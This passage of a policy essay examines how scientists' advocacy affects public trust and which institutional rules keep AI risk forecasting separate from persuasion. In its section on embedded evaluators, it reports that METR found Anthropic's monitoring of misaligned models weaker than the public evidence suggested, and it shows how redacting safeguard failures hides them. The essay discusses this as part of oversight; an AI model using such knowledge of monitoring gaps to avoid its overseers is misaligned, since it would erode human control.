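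Newer studies of policy advocacy mostly agree. In *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists*, van Sebille, Weel and colleagues (2026) gave 996 Dutch adults a text about replacing garden tiles with plants. Average credibility was between 5.1 and 5.3 out of 7 in every version, and the professor who told people what to do scored slightly higher than the one who stuck to facts. However, readers who were less concerned about climate change trusted the advocate a little less, and the advocate didn't make more people feel called to act. Replacing garden tiles is also among the least controversial topics in climate policy.

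*Out of the labs and into the streets* (Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron, 2025) covers a more heated subject, a protest against offshore drilling. In the study, 2,856 Americans read a news story in which a scientist endorsed the protest, joined it or didn't appear. His involvement didn't lower trust in environmental scientists, and there was no sign that it lowered trust in him. It also didn't increase opposition to drilling or donations to climate groups. One reason may be that many people barely noticed him, since only 29 percent of those who read about a scientist mentioned his support when they described the story. The paper also cites an experiment in ten countries by Younger-Khan, Weidmann and Oswald (2024), in which activism didn't hurt scientists' credibility in any country and raised it in some.

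Party politics is different, because endorsing a candidate can reduce trust among the opponent's supporters. In *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, Zhang (2023) recruited 4,260 Americans and told half of them that *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden for president. The rest read about the journal's new page design. Among Trump supporters, the endorsement reduced the belief that *Nature* was well informed by 0.85 standard deviations and the belief that it was unbiased by 0.63, which are large effects. It also reduced the share of Trump supporters who asked to read *Nature*'s articles on vaccines from 37 to 23 percent. Biden supporters trusted the journal only slightly more, and hardly anyone changed their mind about the candidates.

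Trump supporters' trust in American scientists generally fell much less, by 0.13 to 0.16 standard deviations. *A Reproduction of "Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise"* (Papadopoulos, Karatzas and Martin, 2024) confirmed the loss of trust in *Nature* but found weaker evidence that trust in scientists generally fell.

In *Politicized Scientists*, Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024) asked 1,700 Americans to rate invented academics whose profiles included real political tweets, then repeated the test with 2,000 more people. Participants rated strongly Republican academics 39 percent less credible than neutral ones, and strongly Democratic academics 11 percent less credible. The penalty was 9 percent for moderate Republicans and 7 percent for moderate Democrats. In a separate survey, scientists expected a larger penalty than the experiment found.

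The way an expert gives advice can also affect how much people trust him. Post and Bienzeisler ran experiments on three German disputes, with about 2,000 people in each. In one style, a scientist claimed that his findings proved what politicians must do. In the other, he presented the same findings and favored the same policy, but acknowledged other concerns and called for an open debate. The second style raised trust in him by 0.37 to 0.45 points on a seven-point scale in the disputes over domestic flights and wolves. The gain was at most 0.15 in the dispute over school closures during the pandemic, and could have been due to chance. Trust generally rose most among people who disagreed with the scientist's advice.

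Both of those scientists gave policy advice, so the experiment can't show whether forecasters should give any. It does suggest that a forecaster who says "these are the odds, I would pause, and here are the downsides of pausing" will lose fewer readers than one who says "the science demands a pause". Similarly, *The effect of seeing scientists as intellectually humble on trust in scientists* (Koetke, Schumann and colleagues, 2024) found in five studies with 2,034 participants that people put more trust in scientists described as intellectually humble. But two experiments in *Values in environmental research* suggest that scientists who publicly acknowledge their values may lose some credibility, depending partly on whether the audience shares those values.

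### From climate scientists to AI forecasters

These results are encouraging for forecasters who want to recommend a policy, but they apply only partly to AI forecasters. Most of the experiments tested a single message from an invented scientist, whereas AI forecasters are real people who publish for years, and their readers can remember what they called for last time. AI risk estimates are also harder to check than climate science, and Alabrese and colleagues cite economic theory predicting that people punish unwelcome messages more when they can't check the messenger's quality later.

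A lot depends on whether people see a pause the way they see cutting coal emissions or the way they see nuclear power, which is more controversial. Government officials probably see it more like nuclear power. AI danger could also become a partisan issue, now that Trump has called concerns about it a hoax. In another of Alabrese and colleagues' experiments, economists lost credibility with some readers just by sharing research on a politically charged subject. If AI danger becomes that kind of subject, a forecaster could lose many people's trust even without recommending any policy.

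These experiments mainly tested the public, but the readers who matter most are officials and investors. The closest substitute for them is the 135 journalists in Alabrese and colleagues' study. They rated Republican scientists 33 percent less credible than neutral ones and Democratic scientists only 5 percent less, probably because many of the journalists were liberal. Vance is an official, but his "Trojan horse" remark was about companies with products to sell.

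Before the experiment, Zhang asked participants how likely they thought it was that *Nature* had endorsed a candidate. Trump supporters who had thought it not at all likely lost two to three times as much trust as those who were sure it had. This suggests that a forecasting group that expects to campaign one day would probably lose less trust by saying so now than by surprising its readers later.

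## Which rules keep analysis apart from persuasion, and do they work?

A forecasting group follows a simple disclosure rule when it tells readers early on that it may later campaign. Climate scientists, budget offices and central banks work under stricter rules, and AI forecasters have started to borrow some of them. Hardly anyone has tested whether these rules work for AI forecasters, so most of the evidence comes from the fields where the rules began.

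### Relevant but not prescriptive

The UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) requires its reports to be "neutral with respect to policy", a rule usually summarized as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". Its authors may write that a carbon tax of a given size would cut emissions by a given amount, but not that governments should introduce one.

The rule works best when governments have already chosen a goal. In Paris in 2015, they agreed to try to limit warming to 1.5 degrees. Three years later, the IPCC reported that in scenarios that roughly meet this goal, carbon dioxide emissions in 2030 are about 45 percent below their 2010 level. The IPCC could publish such a demanding number without recommending anything because governments had supplied the goal. Governments have not agreed on anything similar for AI, such as the highest yearly chance of catastrophe they would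 accept, so people who write AI reports have to decide for themselves which risks deserve emphasis.

The rule also restrains only the scientists. Governments approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line, and in 2014 they removed most of a passage on international cooperation and several charts that grouped countries by income.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* leaves less room for this kind of editing. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominate people to its advisory panel, but the panel only gives technical feedback to the chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Neither the panel nor the report endorses any policy. This arrangement shifts influence over the text from governments to the chair.

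### The UN panel's first report

The UN General Assembly created its own 40-member scientific panel on AI in 2025 and gave it the climate panel's slogan. Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair it. The panel wrote its first output, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), in about a month and a half and released it on 1 July 2026.

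At the launch, journalists kept asking why the panel's report contained no recommendations. According to the United Nations transcript, Bengio answered that recommendations would politicise the panel's work and "pollute" its ability to provide evidence. He separated truth from preferences and thought that mixing them distorts the truth. The UN has assigned questions of preference to another body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments met the following week. Ressa added that this division makes the report usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila.

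The panel mostly followed the rule, except in its chapter on governance. There it wrote that existing international forums are piecemeal, that "more sustained processes are needed", and that a UN-based platform is "one promising option". The wording is mild, but the panel was suggesting a larger role for the UN, which had created it.

The people presenting the report were less restrained. In a press release, the United Nations (2026) quoted Ressa as calling the risks "too high", which is a value judgement, since two people can accept the same odds and disagree about whether they are too high. The release also quoted the secretary-general, António Guterres, urging leaders to act "without delay". Guterres holds a political office and may call for action, but most readers will have received the evidence and his call together.

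Writing by consensus creates a different problem, because the report can understate what most members believe. Ressa called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because 40 people had to agree on it. Suppose five members put the risk of a catastrophe at 1, 3, 10, 20 and 40 percent. Even if all five are honest, the strongest statement they can all accept is "at least 1 percent", although three of them put it at 10 percent or more.

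The panel's executive summary warns, without giving a probability, that the gap between AI's capabilities and methods of managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". People who put the risk at 0.1 percent and people who put it at 50 percent could both agree with that sentence. The IPCC, by contrast, ties its words to probabilities, so that "likely" means at least a 66 percent chance.

In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) asked the panel to use calibrated language of this kind and to present competing views without playing down the disagreement. They also objected that the panel emphasized advanced AI and catastrophic risk, an emphasis that matches the research interests of some of its most prominent members, and never explained how it chose its topics. They don't doubt those members' integrity.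 But the slogan doesn't cover this problem, because a panel that recommends nothing can still steer governments by choosing what to write about at length.

### One scientist, two roles

Bengio's case is a good test of whether one person can keep analysis and campaigning apart. He signed the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter calling for a pause. The United Nations' *Panel Members* page lists him as co-president of LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build safer AI. On 8 October 2026, three months after the panel's report came out, Bengio (2026) published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an appeal to staff at the leading companies.

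At the UN launch, Bengio openly told journalists that he and Ressa both take part in policy debates outside the panel, as many climate scientists do. He spoke differently in his official role. He reported that some people in the companies think AI could be improving itself within two years, but said he was "agnostic" and had no crystal ball. In February, speaking as chair of the safety report in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio: 'The ball is in policymakers' hands'*, he described which worries were no longer theoretical and left the response to governments.

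In theory, the rules separate analysis from persuasion fairly well. Readers can tell which role each statement belongs to, and 39 other panel members can object if the analysis includes a recommendation.

A rule about which documents may contain Bengio's recommendations can't stop his interests from biasing his judgement without his noticing. In the October appeal he admits that for years he "fell into the trap of motivated reasoning", playing down colleagues' warnings so that he could keep doing work he loved. His interests pushed him towards reassurance then, but they probably push him the other way now that he has staked his reputation on the danger. Fortune (2025) reported that his nonprofit, LawZero, had raised $30 million from donors including Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute.

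A second team with no campaigners on it could summarise the same studies, and readers could compare the two drafts. If one team gave loss of control ten pages and the other gave it one, the choice of chair would clearly matter. Nobody seems to have tried this. A stricter rule would bar Bengio from commenting publicly on questions before the panel, just as judges don't comment on pending cases, but either the panel or the public debate would then lose its best-known scientist.

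### Current law as a benchmark

The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) also makes no recommendations, and its rules require a baseline that projects taxes, spending and debt as if current laws will generally stay as they are. The office presents this baseline as a benchmark for measuring new policies, not as a prediction of what Congress will do. It must also estimate the cost of nearly every bill that a full congressional committee approves. Because politicians choose the bills, the office's economists can't favour a policy by choosing the conditions for a forecast.

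People can still dispute the baseline. Many of the tax cuts that Congress passed in 2017 were due to expire at the end of 2025, so the baseline treated them as expiring, though few people in Washington expected that. When Congress extended them in 2025, the CBO put the cost of the whole act at about $3.4 trillion over ten years. Senate Republicans preferred a "current policy" baseline, which treated the tax cuts as continuing, so that extending them appeared to cost nothing.

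AI forecasters would have more trouble defining current policy than the CBO does, because so much AI policy is voluntary. A company can drop a promise to test its models before release, for example. A forecaster who counts such promises as current policy will publish a lower risk estimate than one who doesn't, even if they agree about everything else.

### A forecast, not a promise

Central banks have to forecast an economy that depends on their own decisions. Sweden's Riksbank publishes the path it expects its interest rate to take and calls it "a forecast, not a promise". In 2012, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago called a bank's forecasts of its own actions "Delphic", after the oracle, and its commitments "Odyssean", after Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him to the mast.

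Listeners easily confuse forecasts with commitments. In August 2013 the Bank of England announced that it wouldn't consider raising interest rates until unemployment had fallen to 7 percent, which it expected to take about three years. Unemployment fell below 7 percent in under a year, and the Bank left rates alone. It had always said that reaching 7 percent would lead it to reconsider rates, not automatically raise them, but many people had planned around the expected date even though it was only a forecast.

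An independent AI forecaster can't commit a government to anything, so every policy in its forecast is an assumption. An AI company, like a central bank, controls some of the policies its forecast depends on. When it estimates the risk from a new model "with our safeguards in place", readers need to know whether it has promised to keep those safeguards or only expects to.

### An AI forecast in this form

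Suppose a forecaster publishes the following in January 2027. The event is an AI catastrophe by 2035, and all the figures are invented.

| Policy | What the forecaster assumes | Chance of this policy | Risk under it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new policy | Laws in force on 1 January 2027 stay; voluntary promises don't count | 50% | 20% |
| Licensing law | By the end of 2028 the US requires approval before release of the most capable models | 40% | 11% |
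| Joint slowdown | By the end of 2028 the US and China both limit the largest training runs, with or without licensing | 10% | 6% |

The forecaster expects an overall risk of 0.5 × 20 + 0.4 × 11 + 0.1 × 6 = 15 percent, which is lower than the 20 percent in the warning.

*Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* suggests that some of the huge disagreement about AI risk comes from people assuming different responses to the risk without saying so. Stefan Schubert coined the term "sleepwalk bias" for underestimating how much society will react to a danger. Two forecasters who agreed on every cell of this table could still publish 20 and 15 percent, and the first would seem more worried only because of an unstated assumption about the response. Publishing the whole table prevents forecasters from switching between the two numbers to suit their audience.

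The risk column has to show how each policy would change the risk, not just how high the risk is in futures where governments adopt it. Alexander notes that prediction markets can't price these effects, because they can only pay out on observed events. The table therefore depends on the forecaster's judgement, and nobody will ever score most of its estimates.

The format can also steer readers toward a policy that the forecaster hasn't recommended. The Bank of England has long based its main forecast on the interest rates that markets expect. If that forecast shows inflation ending up below the 2 percent target, traders conclude that the Bank would like lower rates, although it has recommended nothing. A column that runs 20, 11, 6 similarly looks like an argument for a joint slowdown, unless another column shows how much the slowdown would delay medicines and reduce growth.

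### Outside checks and distance

In a RAND report, Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent teams routinely look for flaws in the most influential forecasting models by rerunning them, changing their assumptions and building competing models. They recommend starting with Biological Anchors, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model, which estimates how much computing power transformative AI would need, partly by comparison with the human brain. Small teams build most of these forecasting models, and hardly anyone has checked them systematically.

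The best evidence that checking works is titotal's critique of the *AI 2027* timelines model. Working from published code, this one blogger found real errors and helped to move one forecaster's median by two years. Sarma and colleagues want universities, governments and civil society groups to do this checking permanently, so that it doesn't depend on volunteers.

Some evidence from public finance supports their other main recommendation, institutional distance. Jeffrey Frankel found in 2011 that official forecasts of growth and budget balances in 33 countries were too optimistic on average, especially three years ahead. Chile, whose finance ministry has to use estimates of trend growth and the copper price from panels of outside experts, largely avoided the problem. One country is weak evidence, but the mechanism makes sense, because an optimistic forecast helps a minister who wants to spend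 more, while an outside panel gains nothing from it.

AI forecasting has few outsiders. Sarma and colleagues thank Cotra and Daniel Kokotajlo, whose forecasts their report discusses, for feedback on it, along with the sceptic Arvind Narayanan. Asking all three was sensible, but Sarma and colleagues also point out that forecasters and AI companies share friends and incentives, which can lead them to make the same mistakes.

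Being independent of AI companies doesn't make anyone neutral on policy either. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) explains moving from Anthropic to METR. Benton thinks the companies are exposing society to more danger than ever before, and warns that humanity may not survive. METR gains someone who knows how people work inside Anthropic and is no longer paid by it. Anyone who wanted evaluators without strong opinions about AI companies would probably have to hire people who know little about them.

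### Telling readers who pays

In the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), Guterres introduced the UN panel as "fully independent". The panel names its donors, who are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund. Tucker and colleagues object that it doesn't publish the amounts or conditions of the donations, or its members' own interests. They don't allege that anyone has captured the panel, but they want it to follow the European Medicines Agency, which keeps a searchable database of its experts' declarations, rather than the IPCC, whose authors declare their interests confidentially to a committee.

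The critics and their publisher also have ties to the field. One of the critics, Virginia Dignum, sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel, and the site that published their article has received money from the Omidyar Network. The critics disclosed her role, and the site's editors disclosed the funding.

A full declaration from an AI forecaster would cover grants, shares in AI companies, open bets, former employers and any campaign groups the forecaster belongs to. It takes little effort and helps readers check for bias. But an experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005) suggests that disclosure can backfire. Volunteers estimated the value of jars of coins with help from advisers who had seen the jars up close. Some advisers earned more if the estimates were too high. Their average suggestion was about $20, but it rose to about $24 when they knew the volunteers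 would be told about this arrangement, possibly because disclosure made them feel free to exaggerate. The volunteers who were told discounted the advice more, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration.

That is presumably why Tucker and colleagues ask for more than disclosure. They also want a standing committee that can remove members from discussions in which they have a stake, and pooled funding, so that no single government pays for a particular report.

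### Evaluators inside the companies

Forecasts of AI progress increasingly depend on facts only AI companies have, such as how much of their research AI already does. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it would give six METR staff access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR and three other organisations. The four organisations publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

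This should make forecasts better informed, but redaction can bias them even if everyone acts in good faith. Suppose evaluators run 100 tests of a model's safeguards, and the safeguards fail 20. The company removes 10 of the failures, because they show how to defeat the safeguards, and 4 of the passes. Readers then see 10 failures in 86 results, a rate of about 12 percent instead of 20, and a forecaster who uses that rate will be too optimistic.

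METR's review of Anthropic's risk report, also from October, contains a real case of this. METR tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in Anthropic's models had been low in July. But its reviewers also saw examples, left out of the public version, that convinced them Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Because METR disclosed this, forecasters at least know in which direction to adjust their estimates, though not by how much. Evaluators could improve on this by publishing how many results of each kind were left out.

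Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners whom American regulators station inside large banks. But after the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York commissioned a review from David Beim, a finance professor, who found that its supervisors had deferred too much to the banks. METR's staff have more reason than those examiners to stay on good terms with their host, because they are there at Anthropic's invitation and the examiners had legal authority.

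### Commitments made in advance

A forecaster who decides when to publish can mislead people without publishing a false number. Suppose a forecaster's honest median for AGI moves a year earlier or a year later every six months, with equal odds. The forecaster publishes earlier dates immediately, because they feel urgent, but holds back later ones for nearly six months. The public date is then a year too early half the time, and six months too early on average.

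Fixed publication dates prevent forecasters from rushing out alarming news. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) proposed that the UN panel's working groups each produce a report every half-year and an update six months later, with special reports on timely topics. The panel has promised an annual report plus briefs on pressing issues "as they arise", which leaves it more discretion over timing. The AI Futures Project updates quarterly in principle, though it called its August and November posts "Q2.5" and "Q3.5". Both posts moved its forecast dates earlier, but so had the ordinary first-quarter update, so there is no sign that the project publishes alarming news sooner than other news.

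A fixed schedule can also be too slow. The UN panel's data ran only to May, and by July Ressa thought that already felt like a while ago. Sarma and colleagues doubt that yearly assessments would be much use if powerful AI arrives in the late 2020s. Forecasters can allow extra updates when a trigger they named beforehand is met, as long as some of the triggers would move the predicted date later. Kokotajlo's revenue triggers of December 2025 could move it either earlier or later.

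Triggers for revising a forecast have to be measurable. Sarma and colleagues suggest reconsidering long timelines when AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or when it automates more than half of AI research. An outside tester could check the first, but the second depends on private company data and on what counts as half of research. Sarma and colleagues are also wary of "trip wires" that would set off a policy automatically, since AI has already passed professional exams and many other supposed milestones without much change in policy. Agreeing to revise a forecast is a much smaller commitment because it binds only the forecaster.

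Medicine has the strongest evidence that committing to an outcome in advance changes what researchers report. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) looked at large American trials of treatments for heart disease. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit. Around then, researchers began registering the outcome they planned to measure before starting a trial, and only 2 of the 25 later trials reported a significant benefit. The fall from 57 to 8 percent suggests that many earlier researchers had been choosing their outcomes after seeing the data, probably without thinking they were doing anything wrong. Other causes may have contributed, such as easy discoveries running out or standard care improving.

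Public scoring works on the same principle, because forecasters can't quietly drop their misses. The CBO regularly publishes reviews of its own errors and finds that its economic forecasts have been about as accurate as private ones. Sarma and colleagues want tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, and would give people who do well in them more weight on long-term questions. That would help only if skill at short-term forecasting carries over to long-term forecasting, and they admit nobody knows whether it does.

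Forecasters can also commit to working with an opponent. Both sides agree on the questions before anyone answers, so neither can choose the wording that suits it. The method revealed that the two sides in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration disagreed partly about timing, but it won't reveal a mistake that both sides share.

### What each rule protects

The table ranks the rules by how well they protect honest reporting. The ratings are judgements, since nobody has compared the rules directly.

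| Rule | Honest reporting | Policy neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| Dates and triggers fixed in advance | Strong, if the triggers are specific | None |
| Outside checks of models | Strong, if the code is public | None |
| Public scoring | Strong for the next year or two, none for extinction | None |
| Stated policy assumptions | Moderate | Strong, if others choose the policies |
| Joint work with opponents | Moderate | Weak |
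| Institutional distance | Moderate | Weak |
| Disclosure of money and holdings | Weak, and may backfire | Weak |
| No recommendations | None | Strong, but doesn't cover choice of topic |

Making no recommendations, the rule that official bodies most like to advertise, ranks last. A panel that follows it can still slant its estimates, or agree on a figure that most of its members think is too low. Stating policy assumptions is the only rule that does reasonably well in both columns, and it requires little more than a longer table.

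None of the rules that separate analysis from persuasion makes a forecast's effect neutral. The IPCC's 2018 report contained no recommendation, but within weeks newspapers and campaigners had turned its figure for 2030 into a warning that the world had 12 years left. In March 2017 the CBO estimated that a Republican plan to replace President Obama's health law would leave 24 million more people without insurance by 2026. The office took no position on the plan, but opponents quoted the number constantly, and the repeal effort narrowly failed in the Senate that July. Withholding the estimate would have helped the plan's supporters instead.
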